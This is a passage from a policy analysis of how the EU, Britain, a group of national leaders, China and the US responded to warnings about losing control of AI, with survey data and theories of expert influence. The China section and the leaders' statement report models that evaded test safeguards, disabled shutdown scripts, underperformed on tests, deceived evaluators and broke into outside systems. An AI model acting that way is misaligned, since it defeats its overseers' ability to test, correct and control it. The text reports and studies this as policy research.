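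Researchers helped to write these words. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants commented. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to set up the British institute, was one of its vice-chairs. Markus Anderljung, who was lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. The link between the people who made the argument and the people who wrote the text is clearer here than in almost any American text.

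Developers must comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign its voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show its compliance another way. From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Stuart Russell had asked the US Senate to create a similar power in 2023.

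The EU therefore gave loss of control more legal force than any of the security establishments did, largely because it is not a security establishment itself. It could treat a misaligned model as an unsafe product without having to decide whether the model was an enemy, a weapon or an intelligence target.

The AI Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a company that used its most capable model only for its own research in California could probably keep it outside the Act. The researchers argue that much of the danger lies in such internal use. The code covers some of the development process, but only for models intended for the market. The Commission's AI Office has no intelligence service, and to judge a company's claims about biological weapons it may need classified information that member states don't have to share. In 2025 it sought outside help through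 a tender worth about €9 million, with a separate lot for loss of control.

### Degrees of uptake compared

| Framing | Britain | France | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile use | Assigned and funded; proposed legal duties fall on essential services | Assigned to INESIA and ANSSI | Defined, assigned and legally binding on developers |
| Loss of control | Defined in tests, assigned to the institute and funded; no duty on developers | Repeated in the Bletchley Declaration; perhaps within INESIA's remit | Defined in the code, assigned to the AI Office and legally binding through the Act |
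| Rivalry | Funded through defence plans | Funded through a military AI agency and support for French companies | Funded through large computing centres |

American officials want to preserve a lead over China in AI, while European officials have no lead and worry about depending on American as well as Chinese companies. In practice, this worry also favours faster AI development. The Commission has promised billions of euros for data centres while asking developers to be careful, and France has at times treated the demand for care as a threat to that expansion.

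### "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

On 16 September 2026, after warnings that month from lab staff and executives, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was already calling colleagues abroad about a response, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He texted Canada's Mark Carney, who replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*).

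Five days after the interview, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Støre is one of the few leaders to have said on the record that warnings from AI companies moved him to act. The warnings did not need a think tank, hearing or advisory board to reach him.

The statement had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were heads of state or government, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

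| Region | First-day signatories |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, European Commission |
| Asia, the Middle East and Oceania | Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa and North America | Canada, Kenya, South Africa |

By the next day the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, were not on the first list. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, where Mistral is based, were also absent from it.

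The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". As evidence they cited systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission, which describes that summer's incidents. They asked for three things:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
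2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.
3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request revives an idea that the UN Secretary-General supported at the Security Council in 2023, an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The text is vague where it would place a burden on someone. It calls for "mandatory" testing without saying who would compel a company, and it mentions capability thresholds but sets none. On the scale of uptake, it repeats the danger and proposes tasks, with no definition, agency, money or law behind them. The Commission was asking for several things it could already require in its own market.

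The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wanted the leaders to go further. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls but said the urgency required practical solutions. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called for immediate limits on using AI to improve AI. The leaders' statement doesn't mention that practice, although it is central to the researchers' case that time is short.

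France's absence from the statement is puzzling, because Emmanuel Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney around the time it took shape. His government was also urging the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. France may have preferred a forum where it has a permanent seat, but that is a guess.

Britain's reasons are a little clearer. It had not signed by 22 September, when *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported the pressure on Burnham to do so. That week he told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles, partly because it is America's closest ally and also works with China (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Trump had rejected limits on AI at the UN hours earlier. A broker who hopes to win American support has some reason not to sign a text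 that the United States opposes.

Britain then built practical links with two of the countries behind the statement. In October it renewed a partnership with Canada to share information on frontier risks and explore joint evaluations (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). In November it signed an agreement with Norway that covers the two countries' AI institutes, cyber agencies and military AI units (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The agreement creates no legal obligations, but testers who compare results will learn things they couldn't learn from a declaration.

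By the end of that month Burnham's four guardrails covered human control, incident reports and independent checks, much as the statement had. He left out the statement's proposal for a new international institution, which would have been the hardest part for Washington to accept. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use the G20 to secure guardrails against loss of control, but only if both the United States and China agree.

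## China

Chinese officials have put more of the argument about losing control of AI in writing than American officials have. In 2026 a national standards committee described models that refuse to shut down and hide their abilities from testers, and the Communist Party's theory journal warned of a threat to human survival. But officials have turned very little of this into binding law for companies.

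### Who gets to advise

China has no open hearings like those where Amodei and Kokotajlo spoke, and its think tanks mostly belong to ministries, universities or the Party. Their scholars disagree with each other but seldom oppose an announced policy in public.

The most direct channel is a lecture to the Politburo, the two dozen officials who lead the Party, at one of their regular study sessions with an outside expert. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. Both hold the title of academician, China's highest for scientists and engineers. State media report what Xi Jinping says at these sessions but not the lecture, so outsiders can't compare the advice with the result. At the 2025 session Xi called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

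Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, also has access to China's top leaders. In March 2024 he met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. They agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving its makers. Three months later Xi sent Yao a personal letter, but it was about teaching and research, so it is poor evidence that the red lines reached Xi.

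Safety arguments travel more slowly through committees. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) noted that the committee's 2025 framework acknowledged help from research labs, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Researchers can therefore help write an official text, much as they did with the EU's code of practice.

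University institutes often deal with foreigners on subjects that governments find awkward. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has, by its own count, held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Scholars can also reach officials through the Party's newspapers. Zeng Yi, who warned the UN Security Council in 2023 about human extinction, told a People's Daily commentator that people might be unable to understand or control a superintelligence. China Daily printed excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views weren't necessarily its own.

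These texts carry very different weight.

| Type of text | Example | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Xi and summaries of Politburo sessions | Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai | The highest political authority, but usually too general to apply to a company |
| Laws and regulations | The 2023 rules on generative AI | Binding on companies |
| Party and government plans | The national emergency plan of February 2025 | Instructions to government bodies |
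| White papers | The May 2025 paper on national security | The government's agreed public position, with no new duties |
| Frameworks from a standards committee | TC260's frameworks of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance that may lead to binding standards |
| Signed essays in Qiushi | The November 2026 essay on AI governance | A view the Party is willing to publish, short of a decision |
| Expert commentaries on a regulator's website | Explanations of the 2025 framework | One expert's reading, which the regulator chose to publish |

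### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 was already interested in loss of control before the scientists met in Beijing in March 2024. In February, it had published a standard for chatbots that dealt mostly with banned content, but in which the committee also told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024, lists loss of control as the last of three "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It describes AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. Its countermeasures for ethical risks cover discrimination and emergency controls in important sectors, but none specifically addresses a model that copies itself.

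The committee went further in September 2025. It described a sudden leap in intelligence that could come before the attempt to gain power, and it added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This time it also proposed remedies, and Sheehan and Singer list "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations, and a requirement that people keep the final decision at critical stages. They add that a new grading system ranks risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely.

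TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treated part of the danger as something that had already happened. It moved misbehaviour by models into the section on flaws in the technology itself, and said that a model pursuing a task may take permissions and resources without authorization, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cited industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke into real outside systems to raise a test score. The last example matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which the company had disclosed less than two months earlier. The framework also said that AI was showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can predict and control.

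This covers most of the researchers' premises, including the one about deception that is missing from the public text of Trump's Memorandum 11. But the committee kept innovation as its "first priority" and didn't propose slowing development.

The framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, told China Central Television that it was guidance, but that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they examine a company. Guidance in China can also lead to standards quickly. Within four months, TC260 drafted a list of standards to implement the first framework, and some of them have taken effect. The ones in effect cover labelling AI-generated content, which is much easier to check than whether a model is hiding something.

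In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and state that users should have the final say over agents' decisions.

### What the leadership has endorsed

The more authoritative texts are vaguer. The government's white paper of May 2025, *China's National Security in the New Era*, sets out Xi's "holistic" idea of security, in which AI is one field among many and political security comes first. The national emergency plan, which the Party and government revised that February, lists AI safety among the risks officials must prepare for. But an official could satisfy the plan by preparing for a wave of faked videos, without considering a model that escapes its developer's control.

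Xi went a little further at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI should "always remain under human control". A commentary on Qiushi's website that month, Framework 3.0 in September and Qiushi's November essay all share a long sentence that ends in almost the same words. The sentence calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses, in that order, extending the list Xi gave the Politburo in 2025.

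In China, a shared sentence like that mostly shows that writers were repeating the leader's wording, whereas in Washington it would be a good clue to who had advised whom. Departures from the formula are more informative, because a writer had to choose the new words and someone else had to approve them.

### The Qiushi essay

*Qiushi*, the Party's main journal of theory, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* on 16 November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan, with no job title or institution. Qing discussed faked recordings, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, but called the loss of human control more alarming. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

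*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning was probably deliberate, because Qiushi's website ran a shortened version eleven days later and kept the whole warning, though some readers may take it as only the journal's own view.

Qing's proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing called for better tools to detect risks, safety red lines and flexible rules that leave companies room to experiment. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing suggested that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is sensible advice for building trust, but it would do little to stop an intelligence explosion. Qing also accused "individual countries", plainly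 meaning the United States, of turning AI into a security issue and using export controls to split the industry.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In official usage it also covers political security, which above all means the stability of Party rule. English-speaking officials argue about whether an AI institute should work on safety or security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but both names have the same literal translation in Chinese.

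TC260's own English version of the 2024 framework uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle. A single sentence about harmful content lists the safety of citizens' lives, national security and "ideological security". The framework also lists foreign export controls as an AI safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips. A foreign reader who sees only the title could easily assume that the whole document is about what Anthropic or the British institute calls AI safety.

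In 2025 Chinese regulators announced that a campaign against the abuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, cited the figure in Time as a sign that China takes AI safety seriously. The campaign targeted things like faked faces and unregistered services, so the figure shows that regulators can act against companies in large numbers, but not that anyone had tested a model for deception.

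The 2024 framework uses "loss of control" once for AI that tries to seize power and once for systems that fail because of improper use or an attack. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa*, Qiushi's term for an intelligence explosion, to mean only a "burst" of intelligence. The official English version of the 2024 warning also drops a hedge. It says "there is a risk", while The Straits Times describes a danger that "could not be ruled out", which is close to the Chinese.

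Some Chinese experts deliberately combine different meanings of AI safety. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the 2025 framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily. A Party official may see no conflict among these goals, but a budget or law meant to serve all three could focus almost entirely on the first two.

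### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It was the clearest case until then of the two states accepting the same premise about AI.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to accept because its premise was narrow. Neither leader had to believe that AI might develop goals of its own, since even a perfectly obedient system could misread a radar signal. Neither had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and no president wants to hand the decision to a machine. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022.

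The statement does not cover what happens before the decision. A leader who has ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack may rely on AI to determine whether the attack is real. In its analysis of Trump's memorandum, Fudan University warned that military AI could speed up a crisis if people trust its output too much, and that countries lack established channels for telling each other about accidents. The Tsinghua-Brookings talks had been running for five years by the time of the Lima meeting, so experts on both sides had experience discussing the subject, but there is no public evidence that they supplied the statement's wording.

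Trump and Xi discussed the subject two years later in Shenzhen. On 20 November 2026, the day after they met, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. That would be broader than the nuclear commitment, but jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's short record of the meeting.

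### Is the concern real?

Chinese officials may be increasingly worried about losing control of AI. The three frameworks support this interpretation, because each is more specific than the last and the third responds to real incidents. Sheehan and Singer looked at whether the 2025 version was meant mainly for foreigners and concluded that its main audience was in China. The drafters had linked the project to China's diplomacy and published it in English, but they released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and the first framework had already led to Chinese standards.

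The other interpretation is that this language serves China's diplomacy and the Party's control at home. In the July commentary on Qiushi's website, Zhong Yan blamed America's market-led approach for the Hugging Face attack and criticized Europe for regulating too strictly, which makes China's policy look like a reasonable middle course. But Zhong also took the danger seriously and brought Western researchers' arguments into the Party's press almost intact, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely and Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips.

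In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His warning was about hostile use of AI, an argument that Chinese and American security agencies find easier to accept. The same month, the state-run Global Times dismissed Anthropic's call to slow AI as a Cold War tactic. Trump had also dismissed the call, describing it as a gift to China.

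The two interpretations can both be true. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, so a government preoccupied with its own authority has a selfish reason to worry. It is more useful to ask how much officials would sacrifice to reduce the risk, which can't be determined from speeches.

| Kind of evidence | What would suggest real concern | What would suggest diplomacy or domestic control |
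|---|---|---|
| Budgets | A published sum for research on alignment and control that grows with spending on AI | Money mainly for content filters and projects abroad |
| Binding rules | Compulsory tests for deception and self-copying, with power to stop training | Duties about content, labels and registration |
| Restrictions on Chinese labs | An order to delay a leading model because its developer can't control it | Action only against foreign models or politically sensitive output |
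| Open-weight models | Limits on releasing the most capable ones | Continued support for releasing them all |

Restrictions on Chinese labs would be the most convincing evidence that Beijing takes AI safety seriously, because they would put China at some disadvantage in its competition with the United States. Beijing had an opportunity to act in August 2026, when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the controls on a British AI Security Institute test. The Straits Times described the incident a month later without mentioning any action by Beijing. Regulators may have spoken to the company in private, which is common in China, so this is only weak evidence of indifference.

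Open weights would be another hard test. In Framework 3.0, TC260 acknowledged that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer can't repair every copy. Yet these models are one of China's main successes abroad, and officials have generally supported them. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) puts the number of Chinese large language models at nearly 1,000. Few of those are at the frontier, so officials could restrict the most capable ones without affecting most of the industry.

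China's existing binding rules fit the second interpretation better. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main reason for them has been concern about politically sensitive content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions monitoring AI risks, but only in general terms.

New legislation could change this. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. Such standards could cover training and a company's internal use of a model, which American rules mostly don't cover. But the word for safety in these standards, *anquan*, can also include content control, so they could deal with content at every stage. A law may also take time, since the government listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and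 then dropped it in 2025. If a draft appears, the most revealing clause will be the one on when, if ever, a regulator may order a Chinese company to stop training a model.

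## Explanations for why some arguments were taken up

Chinese officials have described loss of control in more detail than American officials have, yet they have imposed few duties on companies in response. Evidently a government can understand an argument without acting on it. Five factors might explain why American officials acted on some arguments and not others.

1. Existing mission: an argument succeeds if some agency already had the job of handling that danger before researchers raised it. Otherwise it gets speeches but no budget or deadline.
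2. Named adversary: it succeeds if it blames a hostile state, group or person. Officials do little about a danger with no culprit.
3. A number: it succeeds if someone can test for the danger and set a threshold. Officials put off acting on dangers that nobody can measure.
4. Cost: it succeeds if the remedy is cheap for powerful companies and agencies. Expensive remedies become voluntary or disappear.
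5. Visible incident: it succeeds soon after an event that makes the danger hard to deny, and not before.

The word "before" is necessary in the first explanation because without it, the explanation could never be wrong. A government can always create an agency for a new danger, as Britain did.

### The theories behind them

The idea that officials respond to an adversary draws on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. In their account, someone with authority tells an audience that something it values won't survive unless the government goes beyond normal politics. If the audience agrees, the issue becomes a security issue, whether or not the danger is real.

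Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts by officials, researchers and journalists. Some of the texts name an enemy and call for urgent action, while others describe a risk that nobody in particular is causing and call for precautions and routine oversight. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages by theme and compared a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on AI with Biden's 2023 executive order. Militarization accounted for 10.67% of the labels in the report and 1.60% in the order, while regulation accounted for 3.34% and 20.32%. They concluded that an agency's mandate shapes how it talks about AI, which also supports the explanation from mission. But these figures are only suggestive, because an order that creates rules will naturally mention regulation more than a report on military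 competition.

They also found that most of the scientists' texts presented humanity, not the United States, as in danger. Buzan and Wæver had argued that people rally to a nation more reliably than to humanity, perhaps because a nation has outsiders to define itself against. If so, researchers who warn about everyone's survival start at a disadvantage in a defence ministry. A government that is trying to protect only itself can still protect everyone. For example, if it makes labs guard their models against Chinese spies, the models also become harder for terrorists to get.

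A second theory, from Haas's *Introduction* (1992), is that officials facing complex, technical problems turn to specialists, who explain the causes and help the state identify its interests. Haas called a network of such specialists an epistemic community. Its members have recognized expertise, share beliefs about cause and effect, and want similar policies.

The best-known example is nuclear arms control. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how American strategists and scientists developed the idea, which spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited missile defences because each side might respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on the strategists' theories about one. This counts against the idea that officials need an incident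 before they take up an argument, although the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how close they could come to nuclear war.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) puts more weight on what the treaty's supporters wanted. It argues that successful arms agreements have served several purposes at once, and that this treaty's backers advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage together. Protecting model weights similarly appeals to people with different fears about AI, whereas a pause appeals mainly to those who want to slow AI down.

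The explanation about numbers comes from later research on expert communities. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) summarized studies which found that experts persuade more easily when they have respected quantitative data and when their goals fit an institution's existing norms. It also reported critics' objections that experts may be serving their own interests and that rival groups may be more convincing. The explanation based on cost takes those objections into account.

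The last theory is mostly about timing. In a 1984 book on how American officials set their agendas, John Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have ready, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the streams meet, often because of a crisis or a new government, and it may close quickly. The explanation based on incidents accounts for windows opened by crises but not for those opened by new governments.

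### Belfield's five conditions

In 2020 Belfield took five conditions for influence from Cross's review and applied them to AI researchers. He considered the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, the push for safety and ethics principles, and protests by technology workers. Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he was judging a community he belonged to. He thought all five conditions held, but warned that the window for influence might be shrinking.

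| Condition for influence | Belfield's view in 2020 | The record since |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically prominent | Holds, though the sense of crisis may fade | Holds, and the sense of crisis grew |
| Experts can reach decision-makers and anticipate them | Holds; access should last | Access grew, most of all for company heads |
| Good data exist, and the experts' goals fit existing norms | Holds; the data should improve | Holds for cyberattacks, much less for loss of control |
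| Experts get involved early, or at a technical stage | Holds, but the debate may harden and become political | Held in 2023, much less by 2026 |
| Experts are credible and more united than their rivals | Holds so far; the future is unclear | Credible but divided |

Belfield was most clearly wrong in thinking that the sense of crisis might fade as the subject became familiar. New models kept producing new problems, though he had noted that jumps in capability could keep raising new policy questions.

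His forecast about data was half right. Tests of models' hacking ability improved so much that the White House based its 2026 order on one. Researchers also have far more data on how models behave, but the data on loss of control have become harder to interpret because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

The subject became more political after 2023. That year, a threshold that researchers had suggested could reach a presidential order with little public argument. By September 2026, the president was posting about AI's critics and senators were debating a ban. Researchers still influenced technical details, but politicians had taken over the larger choices.

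Belfield called the community's unity a key question for further research, and the community has since split over racing China, licensing and the importance of present-day harms. Cross proposed that more cohesive expert communities can achieve more, which implies that the split would reduce this community's influence. Adler's history of the arms controllers suggests that full unity isn't necessary, since they were several factions with enough common ground to stand together against their rivals.

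The AI record fits Adler somewhat better. People who disagreed about nearly everything else, including a pause in research, agreed that labs should protect their model weights. Officials acted on the weights proposal and ignored the pause. Agreement on a particular proposal may therefore matter more than unity in general. But intelligence agencies already knew how to stop spies and had no experience of stopping research, which may also explain the difference.

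Belfield also considered researchers' power as scarce employees. In 2018, after about 3,000 Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, Google decided not to renew its contract. Belfield wrote that staff, managers and the government all had to agree before AI companies would work widely on autonomous weapons, so staff could block it. That power looked weaker in 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and the government had other suppliers.

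### A survey of 111 security practitioners

Most evidence about officials' views comes from their public statements, but the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed security practitioners in confidence. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the president's office. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

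| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three threats from AI to US security | Hostile use 72%; automated disinformation 51%; security flaws in AI systems 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| When AI will match people in every field | Median best guess 2032 |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
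| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority said under 1% |
| Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in return for AI leadership | Under 1% for 35% of respondents; 5% or more for 26%; 24% were too uncertain to say |
| Speed of development or safety | Balanced 38%; safety 32%; speed 29% |
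| Biggest gaps in defending against AI threats | Speed of response 59%; laws and regulations 48%; coordination with companies 38% |
| Arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons | 61% in favour, 10% against, 17% uncertain |
| Should people make any decision to use nuclear weapons? | 96% said yes |

The most widely reported result was that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That is about 34 of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, and fewer than a third of the whole sample. Respondents chose ranges instead of exact figures, and nine of the 34 put the risk and their limit in the same range, so some of them may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit. The safer figure is 45%, the share (about 25 of the 56) who put the risk in a higher range than their limit.

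The press release misstated another figure. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. But in the full report, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave, which means half of them put the chance at 33% or higher.

Recruitment is a more serious problem. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to those who finished. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably produced too many people who already thought AI was an important policy issue, and 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities as part of their jobs. The foreword describes the sample size as a safeguard against bias in either direction, but a larger sample doesn't correct bias caused by how people were chosen.

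The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. One of its staff called the results a "wake up call for policymakers". The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and the report includes findings the funder might not have liked, such as respondents who thought AI was overhyped and a larger share leaning towards speed than might be expected. But the project set out to study loss of control, and people who worry about it may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions, so the percentages are not a reliable measure of what American security officials in general think.

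### Did officials neglect loss of control because they didn't believe in it?

Most respondents who had worked in security agencies did not think loss of control was a remote danger. This is evidence against the common explanation that officials spent much less effort on it than on cyberattacks or China because they thought it was unlikely.

The slanted sample weakens that result but doesn't overturn it. Even if all 239 people who were invited but didn't finish the survey would have put the chance of AI escaping human control below 10%, roughly a quarter of everyone invited would still have put it at 10% or higher. The invitation list was also selective, so this is weak evidence about the average official, but it does show that the belief was easy to find among experienced security staff.

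It is less clear what respondents meant by AI operating outside human control. They gave it a median chance of one in three, yet only 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, according to the press release. Many of them must have pictured something short of mass death, perhaps a rogue program that people can't shut down but can live with. That belief is milder than Christiano's or Kokotajlo's.

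They also ranked the danger below others. Far more of them listed hostile use among their top three threats than listed people ceding agency to AI, which of the leading answers was the closest to loss of control. An official can believe in a danger and still work on something else that seems more urgent or easier to handle.

When respondents explained the neglect in their own words, they often said there was no threshold, framework or process for turning a warning sign into a decision. The officials who told Gladstone AI that the problem belonged to another department had made a similar point. Both accounts fit the explanation that the problem fell outside officials' missions better than the explanation that officials disbelieved the arguments.

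The Pentagon has acknowledged the alignment problem and decided to accept the risk. In its AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Of the 25 respondents who answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, 70% thought AI was already raising the risk of bioweapons development or would within two or three years. Officials have nonetheless set no public threshold for biological uplift, so belief among specialists was evidently not enough in biology either.

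Disbelief may explain more at the top of government. Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction, and a president's doubts can outweigh the views of many people below him. The survey also can't show what officials thought in 2023, when there was much less evidence. Its result is more striking, however, because respondents already took the danger seriously before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, six days after the last answers came in.

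### Testing the five explanations

The table compares each explanation's prediction with US federal policy in December 2026. It also covers 2024 for civil rights, because policy on that issue reversed in between.

| | Hostile use | Rivalry | Loss of control | Pausing | Civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials did | A lot on cyberattacks, little on biology | A lot | Some, mostly voluntary for companies | Nothing | Adopted rules in 2024, removed them in 2026 |
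| Existing mission | Partly right: biology had agencies too | Right | Right | Right | Wrong in 2024, right in 2026 |
| Named adversary | Partly right: bioterrorists are adversaries too | Right | Partly right: officials did something without one | Right | Wrong in 2024, right in 2026 |
| A number | Right | Wrong: nobody can measure a decisive lead | Partly right: officials did something without an agreed test | Right | Right in 2024, wrong in 2026 |
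| Cost | Partly right: export controls hurt Anthropic | Partly right: chip controls hurt Nvidia | Right | Right | Wrong in 2024, right in 2026 |
| Visible incident | Right | Wrong: the chip controls needed none | Partly right: a quick response, but a weak one | Wrong: incidents didn't help | Wrong in 2024, right in 2026 |

This test is rough because it covers only five cases, the explanations overlap, and anyone choosing explanations now already knows how the cases turned out. The specific cases an explanation gets wrong are more informative than its total score.

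Officials treated biological weapons differently from cyberattacks, and the strength of the evidence explains this better than agency missions or the presence of an adversary. Both threats involve adversaries and fall within the missions of existing agencies, but tests of hacking gave officials stronger evidence than tests in biology. Claude Mythos Preview also provided a visible event of a kind, although it was a demonstration and not an attack.

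The rivalry argument succeeded without evidence from tests or incidents. No test can show that the first country to build general AI would dominate the rest, and no incident preceded the 2022 chip controls. Yet in 2025 the Commerce Department told its renamed AI institute to focus on "demonstrable risks". Officials seem to have asked for stronger proof of a danger when the response might slow American companies down than when it required them to move faster.

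Cost to companies does not explain which arguments were taken up where an adversary is involved. The chip controls cost Nvidia sales in China for years, and the export controls of June 2026 briefly took Anthropic's best models off the market. Powerful companies can apparently lose when officials see a strong security case against them.

Incidents changed policy less than Kingdon's theory might suggest. Within three months of the Hugging Face attack, companies and the White House agreed on controls, but the controls remained voluntary. A pause gained prominent supporters but no official support. The attack brought the problem to officials' attention without changing the politics, and Kingdon's theory holds that a policy window requires both attention to the problem and a favorable political climate.

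Four of the five explanations appear to fit the outcome for civil rights in 2026, but mostly by coincidence. The agencies' missions, the lack of an adversary and the cost of the rules were much the same in 2024, when Biden's officials adopted the rules, and no incident prompted their removal. None of the five explanations includes the change of president. Any account of American policy has to, because a new president can remove in a day rules that an expert community spent years getting adopted.

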